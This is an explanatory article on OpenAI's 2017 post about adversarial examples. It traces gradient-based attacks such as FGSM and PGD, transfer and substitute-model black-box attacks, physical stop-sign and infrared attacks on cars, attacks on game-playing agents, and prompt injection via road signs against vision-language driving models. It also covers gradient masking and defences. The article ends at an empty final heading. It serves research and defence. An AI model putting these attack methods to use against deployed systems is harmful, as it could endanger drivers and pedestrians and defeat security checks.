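# OpenAI's 2017 post "Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples"

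## Adversarial examples before the post

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In the best-known kind, someone alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. In February 2017 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, published a short post, "Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples", by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark. The post appeared about three years after the phenomenon got its name, and more than a decade after security researchers had begun to study attacks on spam filters.

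### Classifiers and gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier combines these numbers with its parameters, or weights, to compute a score for every label. It then converts the scores into probabilities and returns the label with the highest probability. Researchers call that probability the model's confidence.

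Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in many successive layers. A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It compares the network's outputs on labelled pictures with the right answers, expresses the error as a single number, the cost J, and adjusts the weights to lower it. To find out which way to adjust them, the algorithm computes a gradient, which lists how much the cost changes when each weight changes slightly. The same calculation, known as backpropagation, also works with the weights held fixed and the pixels allowed to vary. It then gives the gradient with respect to the input, which an attacker can use to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the error.

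### From spam filters to neural networks

People had reasons to mislead classifiers long before neural networks became good at recognising pictures. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, which in effect add up a weight for each feature of a message. An attacker could get a message past such a filter with a limited number of carefully chosen changes, according to the history of the field in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020).

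*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced the use of gradients in evasion attacks. The attacker starts with a malicious file that a detector flags, then uses the gradient of the detector's score to alter the file until it passes as harmless. The attack easily evaded detectors of malware in PDF documents. Against a linear detector, gradient attacks of this type needed fewer than ten added keywords, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018). The method also works on images. *AdversariaLib* (2016) includes an example, adapted from the 2013 work, in which the attack alters a handwritten 3 step by step until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

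The term "adversarial examples" dates from the end of 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same weakness in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated finding such examples as an optimisation problem, seeking the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a given wrong label to a correctly classified image while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. A general-purpose optimiser found an approximate solution for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of illustrations, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

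Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. The group tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of possible images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

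### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed nearly the opposite explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, and that unusual pockets of inputs are not needed to explain the problem.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts its argument with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight, so that every change raises the score. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

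With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, each pixel contributes an average of only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they shift the score by 1.0 if each change has the same sign as the pixel's weight. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, if the weights are all of similar size. The aligned perturbation is therefore about a hundred times as effective as random noise that changes every pixel by the same amount. The gap widens as images get larger, because the aligned shift grows with the number of pixels and the random one only with its square root.

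A deep network has no single weight per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, however, that designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Over a short distance, then, the gradient with respect to the input should do the job that the weights do in the linear case. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

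Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the cost. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the cost for the correct label. One pass of backpropagation gives ∇ₓJ, the gradient of that cost with respect to every pixel. The sign function then replaces each value in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero). The sizes of the values don't matter because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may as well change every pixel by the full amount allowed. The attacker multiplies the signs by ε and adds them to the image. FGSM needs only this one step, whereas the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues required a slow search for each image.

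In a famous demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The panda is a single example, but the paper also gives error rates for the attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the changes are visible but the digits remain legible. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Under the linear account, a less linear model should behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored reference point, still misclassified 55.4% of the altered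 digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, later traced the weakness to faint patterns in the data that people do not notice but that do predict the label. They trained a network only on perturbed pictures with randomly chosen target labels, which look wrong to a person, and it still correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks of many small steps beat a single step. They propose instead that the images a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" extend through nearly every dimension of image space, so that any picture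 lies close to one of them, but they add that the field has reached no consensus.

### Transfer, and attacks without access

FGSM requires the network's weights, because the attacker needs them to run backpropagation. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, like an ordinary user of a commercial service.

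Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half, enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, and tested the images on the other networks. A network with different layer sizes but the same training half misclassified 98% of them, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size produced error rates under 3%. Transfer between the two halves was much weaker at the original, smaller perturbation size, with an error rate of 5.9%.

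Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that different networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. This would explain why two networks share adversarial examples, which would be odd if the examples sat in tiny pockets peculiar to each network. They tested the idea by giving examples made for a maxout network to two other models. Where both models erred, a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the less linear RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They conceded that this left part of the transfer unexplained. Recent measurements support their claim about the shape of the regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 test images and looked for the nearest change of label along dozens of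 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which does not fit isolated pockets.

Transfer makes it practical to attack a hidden model. *Breaking things is easy*, a December 2016 blog post by Papernot and Goodfellow, describes how an attacker can query the model, train a substitute on its outputs, and attack the substitute.

### Printed and photographed images

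All these attacks fed altered inputs directly into the model. A robot or a phone gets its input from a camera, and a change of a few brightness levels per pixel might well be lost when the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016).

They used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and had full access to its weights. For each setting they made adversarial versions of 102 randomly chosen images and printed these and the originals on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, holding it roughly straight on but not carefully controlling angle or distance. Software then cropped each picture from the photograph and passed it to the network. They compared FGSM with two attacks that take many small steps. The "basic iterative" attack repeats FGSM with a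 step of one brightness level, staying within ε of the original. The "least-likely class" attack steers the image towards the label that the network had rated least probable. ε ranged from 2 to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of images that the network labelled correctly at ε = 16 and, in the last column, the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

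| Attack (ε = 16) | Unaltered images, photographed | Adversarial images, digital | Adversarial images, photographed | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

FGSM, the crudest of the three attacks, was the weakest on digital files but held up best when the images were photographed. The camera barely affected it but destroyed most of the finely tuned perturbations of the least-likely-class attack. At ε = 16, the classifier mislabeled about two-thirds of the photographed FGSM images. It also mislabeled about a fifth of the photographs of unaltered images, so the attack accounts for some 43 percentage points. At ε = 2 the difference was about 11 points. An attacker who can choose the picture does better. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images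 on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on the photographed FGSM images at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%.

They had made no effort to help the perturbations survive, so the figures are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The figures also cover only flat sheets of paper photographed from the front and an attacker who had the model's weights. For the black-box case, the paper has only a demonstration, in which a phone app running a different model recognised a printed photograph of a washing machine but mislabelled the adversarial versions. Working separately in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues misled face-recognition systems with adversarial patterns printed for glasses frames.

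### Two defences

In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that they knew "many different ways of attacking machine learning models" and "very few ways of defending." Two of those defenses matter for the post.

Adversarial training adds the attacker's inputs to the lessons. At each step the training algorithm takes a batch of ordinary images, applies FGSM to them using the network's current weights, and trains on both versions with the correct labels. In the formulation of Goodfellow and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

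α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

with α = 0.5, so that clean and altered images count equally. Because the weights keep changing, the algorithm makes new adversarial examples throughout training, each aimed at the network as it then stands. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but their slow search made this expensive, and the speed of FGSM is what made it practical. On MNIST, a maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% with this training.

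Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the training images but changes their labels. It adapts a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. The defender first trains a network that divides its scores by a setting called the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. A high T spreads the probability over several labels. The defender then runs the training images through this network and uses the resulting probabilities as new labels, so a sloppily written 7 might be labeled "7 with probability 0.8, 1 with probability 0.15", and so on. A second network, usually of the same design, trains on these labels at the same high temperature. The defender then sets T back to 1 for use. The method is meant to produce a smoother model, whose output changes less when the pixels change slightly, so that small perturbations are less likely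 to fool it.

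## What the post said in February 2017

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) is dated 24 February, but it was probably online at least a week earlier, because a LessWrong user called ike (2017) linked to a post with the same title on 17 February. Goodfellow and Papernot had published much of the technical text, in nearly the same wording, on 15 February in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* on their joint blog, Clever Hans. Goodfellow then worked at OpenAI, and Papernot was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University. Papernot and Goodfellow explained when they launched the blog that they had also built cleverhans, an open-source library for testing models against adversarial examples.

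The two versions share their account of gradient masking, a defence that hides the gradient from the attacker without correcting the model's errors, and most of their explanation of why defence is hard. OpenAI's version adds reasons for an AI laboratory to care about adversarial examples. It calls them "a concrete problem in AI safety", describes printed images that fool a classifier through a phone camera, warns about altered stop signs, and discusses attacks on agents that play video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had just reported the attacks on agents. OpenAI put that paper on its site on 8 February, and the paper's five authors and Jack Clark signed the post.

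OpenAI's version leaves out some of the Clever Hans text. Goodfellow and Papernot had compared machine learning with cryptography, where the defender seems to have the advantage, and with physical conflict, where the attacker does. They wrote that no one yet knew whether defending a model was hopeless in theory. OpenAI's version ends instead with a call for researchers to work on the problem and an invitation to join the company.

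The post defines adversarial examples and describes several of them. It then covers two partial defences and the failure of gradient masking, and gives reasons why defence is hard. It contains no new experiments.

### The definition

The post defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The Clever Hans version is almost identical. Goodfellow (2018) credited the definition to the OpenAI post and his co-authors on it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture to security researchers. He had coined the term himself while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, but he conceded that the field had no standard definition.

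One of the three consequences Goodfellow drew from the wording was that an attacker need not start from an ordinary image and change it slightly, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. His example was an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. He had taken it to confuse a vision model, which tagged it only as "material".

The definition also measures mistakes against the correct answer, regardless of what a human would perceive. Optical illusions fool people, and Goodfellow hoped for machines that would be harder to fool.

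An input designed to fool a model is an adversarial example even if the attack fails. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use that rate to compare defences.

A stop sign with stickers on it is visibly altered, so it fits this definition better than the original one. But this definition allows any input, so someone has to decide the right answer for each one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by limiting the perturbation to a small ε and assuming that the label stays the same. Goodfellow called this setup a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but is a poor model of real security problems.

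### Why defence is hard

OpenAI wrote that two standard ways to make networks more robust, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), generally gave no practical protection against adversarial examples. Only adversarial training and defensive distillation had provided a significant defence, but an attacker with more computing power could break both.

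The first reason the post gave for the difficulty of defense was the lack of a good theory of how attackers construct adversarial examples. To attack a picture x with label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, with no entry larger than ε, that maximizes the cost J(θ, x + δ, y). For a linear classifier this problem has an exact solution, so a defender can compute the worst case and check whether the classifier still outputs y. The cost of a deep network is non-convex, so it can have many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs uphill from the original image may stop on a low one. A failed attack therefore shows only that this particular search failed. To show that no harmful perturbation exists, the defender needs a mathematical argument that covers every allowed perturbation, and the post said such arguments were very hard to make.

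The post also pointed out that a secure model has to give good outputs for every possible input, while models normally work well only on the small fraction they are likely to encounter. Checking every input is infeasible. If an attacker can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, moving each by at most one brightness level, the image has up to 3^150,528 variants, or roughly 10^71,820. Test-set accuracy measures performance on typical images, but an attacker needs only one image that the model gets wrong and, as Goodfellow later noted, can then send it repeatedly.

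The last reason was that none of the defences the authors had tested could adapt. Each blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defence. Goodfellow and Papernot explained this better in the Clever Hans version, using the example of a model trained on adversarial examples from quick, one-step methods such as FGSM. The model usually resists new examples of the same kind, but slower, many-step attacks usually still fool it. They compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. They suggested modelling something better on differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about an individual from an algorithm's output. Its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or invents later.

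OpenAI's version states the conclusion without this example and gives no error rates for any defence. The claim about adaptation generalised from a few defences devised in the three years or so after the 2013 paper. The other two reasons don't depend on that short record.

### Attacks on game-playing agents

The post's evidence that adversarial examples could change a system's actions, and not just the labels an image classifier gives, came mainly from Huang and colleagues. They attacked the policies of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each policy was a neural network that took in what the agent saw and chose an action.

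The experiments used four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, the researchers trained policies with the DQN, TRPO and A3C algorithms. They trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, from different random starting weights, and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. For some combinations, they kept only one. Each reported result is an average over ten runs of the game.

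A policy's input was the last four game frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. To use FGSM, the attacker needs a correct answer to push the network away from, but a game frame has no label. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy played well and treated its preferred action as the correct one. A DQN policy estimates the value of each action and takes the highest, so a tiny change in the picture almost never changes the output, and the gradient is zero. For the attack, Huang and colleagues converted the estimated values into probabilities, which restored a usable gradient, and left the policy itself unchanged.

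In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn about that many values from black to white. For a given ε, this method lowered scores the most. In one Pong frame, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

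The attack at ε = 0.001 would not work through an 8-bit image. Such an image records brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding removes a change of 0.001. Huang and colleagues said that these inputs are indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8 bits. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after any such rounding and just before they reach the policy. Someone with that much access could presumably do worse things. The post correctly mentions perturbations too subtle for a human to perceive, but the smallest are also too subtle for a camera with 8-bit output to record.

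The attack also worked without access to the policy's weights, though it did less damage the less the attacker knew. Huang and colleagues made perturbations for one policy and applied them to another, trained either with the same algorithm from different starting weights or with a different algorithm. In most games, perturbations made for a policy from a different algorithm still lowered the score significantly, particularly at larger ε. With the few-pixel attack, changing algorithms made little difference in most cases. The attacker could still train on the same game in all of these tests.

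The post also cites Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir at the University of Nevada, Reno, who had attacked an agent during its training. Neither experiment involved a physical object, but Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might one day confuse a car's lane-following policy. Takami Sato and colleagues later showed that patches on a road surface can make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver has time to react, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

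### The stop sign

The post's most concrete warning was that attackers could use stickers or paint to make an autonomous vehicle read a stop sign as "yield" or some other sign. It cited a paper by Papernot and others that discussed the idea. The physical evidence in the post was adversarial images printed on paper and photographed with a phone.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. A perturbation that works from one position might fail from the next, so the car would read the sign correctly most of the time. They photographed stop signs from a car window, cropped out 100 of them, and made adversarial versions to fool YOLO, which detects and labels objects in a scene. They printed these on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres,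 which is equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign on the road. The table shows how often YOLO found a stop sign. L-BFGS is the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues had used.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate, and at 1.5 metres none had any effect. But at 1.5 metres the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for the attacks to prevent. In another test, however, Lu and colleagues made FGSM patterns against a separate sign classifier, using 30 other photographs, and these coarser patterns worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that each perturbation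 works best at a particular distance. They had not tried to make one that worked at many distances, and they asked whether anyone could.

OpenAI answered within about a week. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, published on 17 July, Athalye (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier mistook one picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but recognised the cat when he enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002. He then looked for a perturbation that would fool the classifier on average over many randomly rescaled copies of the picture, rather than from a single viewpoint. By adding random rotations, shifts and noise, he produced a single image that remained adversarial under all of these changes. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) presented the method the same month in a paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. This answered Lu and colleagues' question, but for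 a classifier and a picture of a cat rather than a detector and a road sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took the same idea to real stop signs, in work first posted that July. They searched for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

Here the xᵢ are pictures of stop signs, both photographs and synthetic variations, from different distances and angles and in different light. The mask M confines the change to a few patches on the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the patches to match each picture. J is low when the classifier f gives the attacker's chosen label y*, in this case "Speed Limit 45". The first term keeps the change small, λ sets its weight, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The patches are shaped to look like graffiti,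 which drivers are used to ignoring.

Their classifier classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions in a stationary test, 5 to 40 feet away. Its confidence was sometimes low, in one case 37% against 31% for "Stop". They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without stickers, the classifier recognised the sign every time.

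The post had predicted this result, but the conditions favoured the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves, had full access to the weights, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped somewhat randomly instead, the attack's success rate at producing the chosen label fell to about 70% on one classifier and 60% on another, though the classifiers still gave a wrong label in at least 90% of cases.

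A car has to detect a sign before it can identify it. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickered signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, another common detector. Eykholt and colleagues replied in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which extended their method to attack YOLO. By the end of the year, the objections about angles and detectors were both much weaker, though nobody in this exchange had tested a car that people could buy.

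### Tests on commercial cars

The first large test of that kind was *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of top-selling car brands. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but not against the rest, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. This is partly due to what the researchers call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign at some location, it keeps the sign in memory even if the camera loses sight of it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the system throughout the car's approach, while a fake sign may need to work only briefly. When UC Irvine (2025) publicised the research, it emphasised that such attacks could cause speeding and unintended emergency braking,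 which sounds more alarming than the low overall success rate suggests.

Fake signs have since become much more effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a recognition system classifies as a traffic sign. The group drove cars from two leading brands past such pictures, ten times in each scenario, and in 97% of the runs the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. They had no access to the cars' models. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in the group's pictures, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The road tests took place on a sunny afternoon and measured what appeared on the display. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where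 a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

Research models still misread altered signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four standard networks on a real speed-limit sign, about 19% of which was covered by two paper bars designed with the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Each network was shown the sign from four distances, and together they read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A new training method raised this to 12, but the paper did not test it against attackers who have direct access to the defended network. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected a pattern onto a sign with an infrared torch instead of using stickers. People cannot see the pattern, but many car cameras can detect it. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack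 succeeded up to 100% of the time in some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The researchers reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others.

A misread sign does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites tests in which an attack made one component miss more than 70% of objects without affecting the overall driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans its route. According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake.

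Newer driving systems that can read text have a different weakness. *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that puts misleading written instructions in the visual input of models that process both images and language. Its developers tested it on driving and drone models and on a real robotic vehicle. The Drive reported that a sign reading "Proceed" could direct a self-driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Anyone can read the sign, and the attack needs no pixel-level perturbation, but the sign is still an adversarial example in the 2017 post's sense because someone designed it to make the model err.

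## Hiding the gradient, and how defences have fared since

Most of the attacks described so far follow a gradient, so a defender might try to hide it. OpenAI devoted the post's longest technical argument to why this defence, called gradient masking, fails.

### A model that returns only "airplane"

OpenAI's thought experiment starts with an image classifier that can run in two modes. In the first, it returns probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, and the attacker can use the gradient to find changes that favour "cat". In the second, the classifier returns only the most likely label. A tiny change to a picture of an airplane almost never alters that label, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose which changes to make. But the classifier makes the same decisions in both modes, so an altered airplane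 that it labels a cat in the first mode is also labelled a cat in the second.

The attacker can get the missing direction from another model. Suppose that a picture is a single number x between 0 and 1, and that the defended model returns "cat" when x > 0.5 and "airplane" otherwise. The attacker has an airplane at x = 0.45 and can move it by up to 0.06, which is too little for a person to see anything but an airplane. The slope of the model's output at 0.45 is zero, so FGSM leaves x where it is. The attacker instead submits many values of x, records the labels, and fits a smooth curve for the probability of "cat", such as

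p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

At x = 0.45, this substitute model gives "cat" a probability of 27% and has a slope of about 3.9, so the attacker knows to increase x. Adding 0.06 moves the picture to 0.51, where the substitute gives "cat" 55% and the defended model also returns "cat".

The attack can still work if the substitute is slightly wrong. If the substitute's curve crossed 50% at x = 0.48, a push of 0.04 would fool the substitute but not the defended model, while a push of 0.06 would fool both. When the input is a single number, the attacker could also try both directions. An image has far too many combinations of raised and lowered pixels to try, so a substitute's gradient is much more useful there.

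### Attacks on commercial services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had introduced the term "gradient masking" and tried the substitute attack on real services. Their attacker starts with a small set of pictures, such as ten of each digit, and has the target model label them. The attacker trains a substitute on these labels and uses its gradient to find, for each picture, a direction in which the output changes quickly. Adding a copy of each picture, moved a short step in that direction, doubles the set. The target labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the process repeats, turning 100 pictures into 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures help the substitute learn where the target switches from one label to another. When Papernot and colleagues made new pictures by adding random noise instead, the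 substitutes failed to learn.

They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier without revealing its design. The classifier was right 94.97% of the time. The attack evidently didn't need an accurate substitute. One that started from 150 test images was right only 81.20% of the time, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it, using FGSM at ε = 0.3. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It was right only 67.00% of the time, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples.

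The same attack caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, with only 800 queries to each. The substitutes were logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues used only the labels, as in OpenAI's thought experiment. But none of the three models had a defence, and the researchers had trained them all on digits through their own accounts. A perturbation of 0.3 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, though people can still read the digits.

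### Masking in the two original defences

OpenAI wrote that adversarial training and defensive distillation both accidentally perform "a kind of gradient masking". As evidence, it said that adversarial examples made using another model often succeed when a direct attack fails.

Papernot and colleagues trained distilled networks on MNIST at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it to these networks directly, but succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute model to craft the adversarial examples.

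Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a network trained at temperature T = 100 gives the right label a score of 1,000 and another label 0. During training, the network divides the scores by 100, so the wrong label gets a probability of about 0.005%. In use, T is 1, and the wrong label's probability is about e^−1000, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cost then vanishes too. But the label with the highest score is the same at every temperature, so resetting T corrects no mistakes. An attacker with the weights can divide the scores by 100 again to restore the gradient.

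In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported that distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and introduced new attacks that also worked on distilled networks. Six months later, OpenAI still listed distillation as one of two methods that gave a significant defence.

The evidence on adversarial training was mixed. Papernot and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples of one size and attacked them with FGSM examples of the same size or larger. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

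| ε in training | ε in attack | Direct attack | Transferred from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with the network's own gradient should do at least as well as one who relies on a substitute model. But examples transferred from a substitute worked much better than the direct attack against the network trained at ε = 0.15, which suggests that its gradient was misleading. The network trained at ε = 0.3 shows no clear sign of this. Both methods had little success against it at an attack size of 0.3, and the direct attack succeeded almost three times as often as the transferred one at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations masks the gradient, while training against larger ones can block the substitute attack. OpenAI's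 post omits this distinction, although Papernot and Goodfellow co-wrote both texts.

The direct attacks in the table took only one step, so the 0.91% doesn't rule out that an attack with more steps would have succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites later work by Florian Tramèr and others on networks that learn to make their gradients point the wrong way. One-step training allows this because it checks each picture at a single altered point, the one where FGSM lands. The network can lower its training loss by labelling all the nearby pictures correctly, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM lands on a harmless one. OpenAI's claim was therefore a reasonable warning about one-step adversarial training, but it was too broad to apply to adversarial training in general.

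### Multi-step adversarial training

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks against a much stronger attack. They looked for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within ε of the original image and repeats the step

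x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. This is close to the "basic iterative" attack of Kurakin and colleagues, with a random starting point. Bending the gradient at the original image no longer helps the network much, because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step. The drawback is the cost, since every step needs another pass of backpropagation for each batch of training images.

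Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to about eight brightness levels out of 255 (ε = 0.031). The network still classified 47% of the images correctly. They saw no signs of masking and could not refute Madry and colleagues' claims. They noted that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training against changes limited pixel by pixel gives little protection when an attacker measures the size of the change differently.

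### Seven of nine defences

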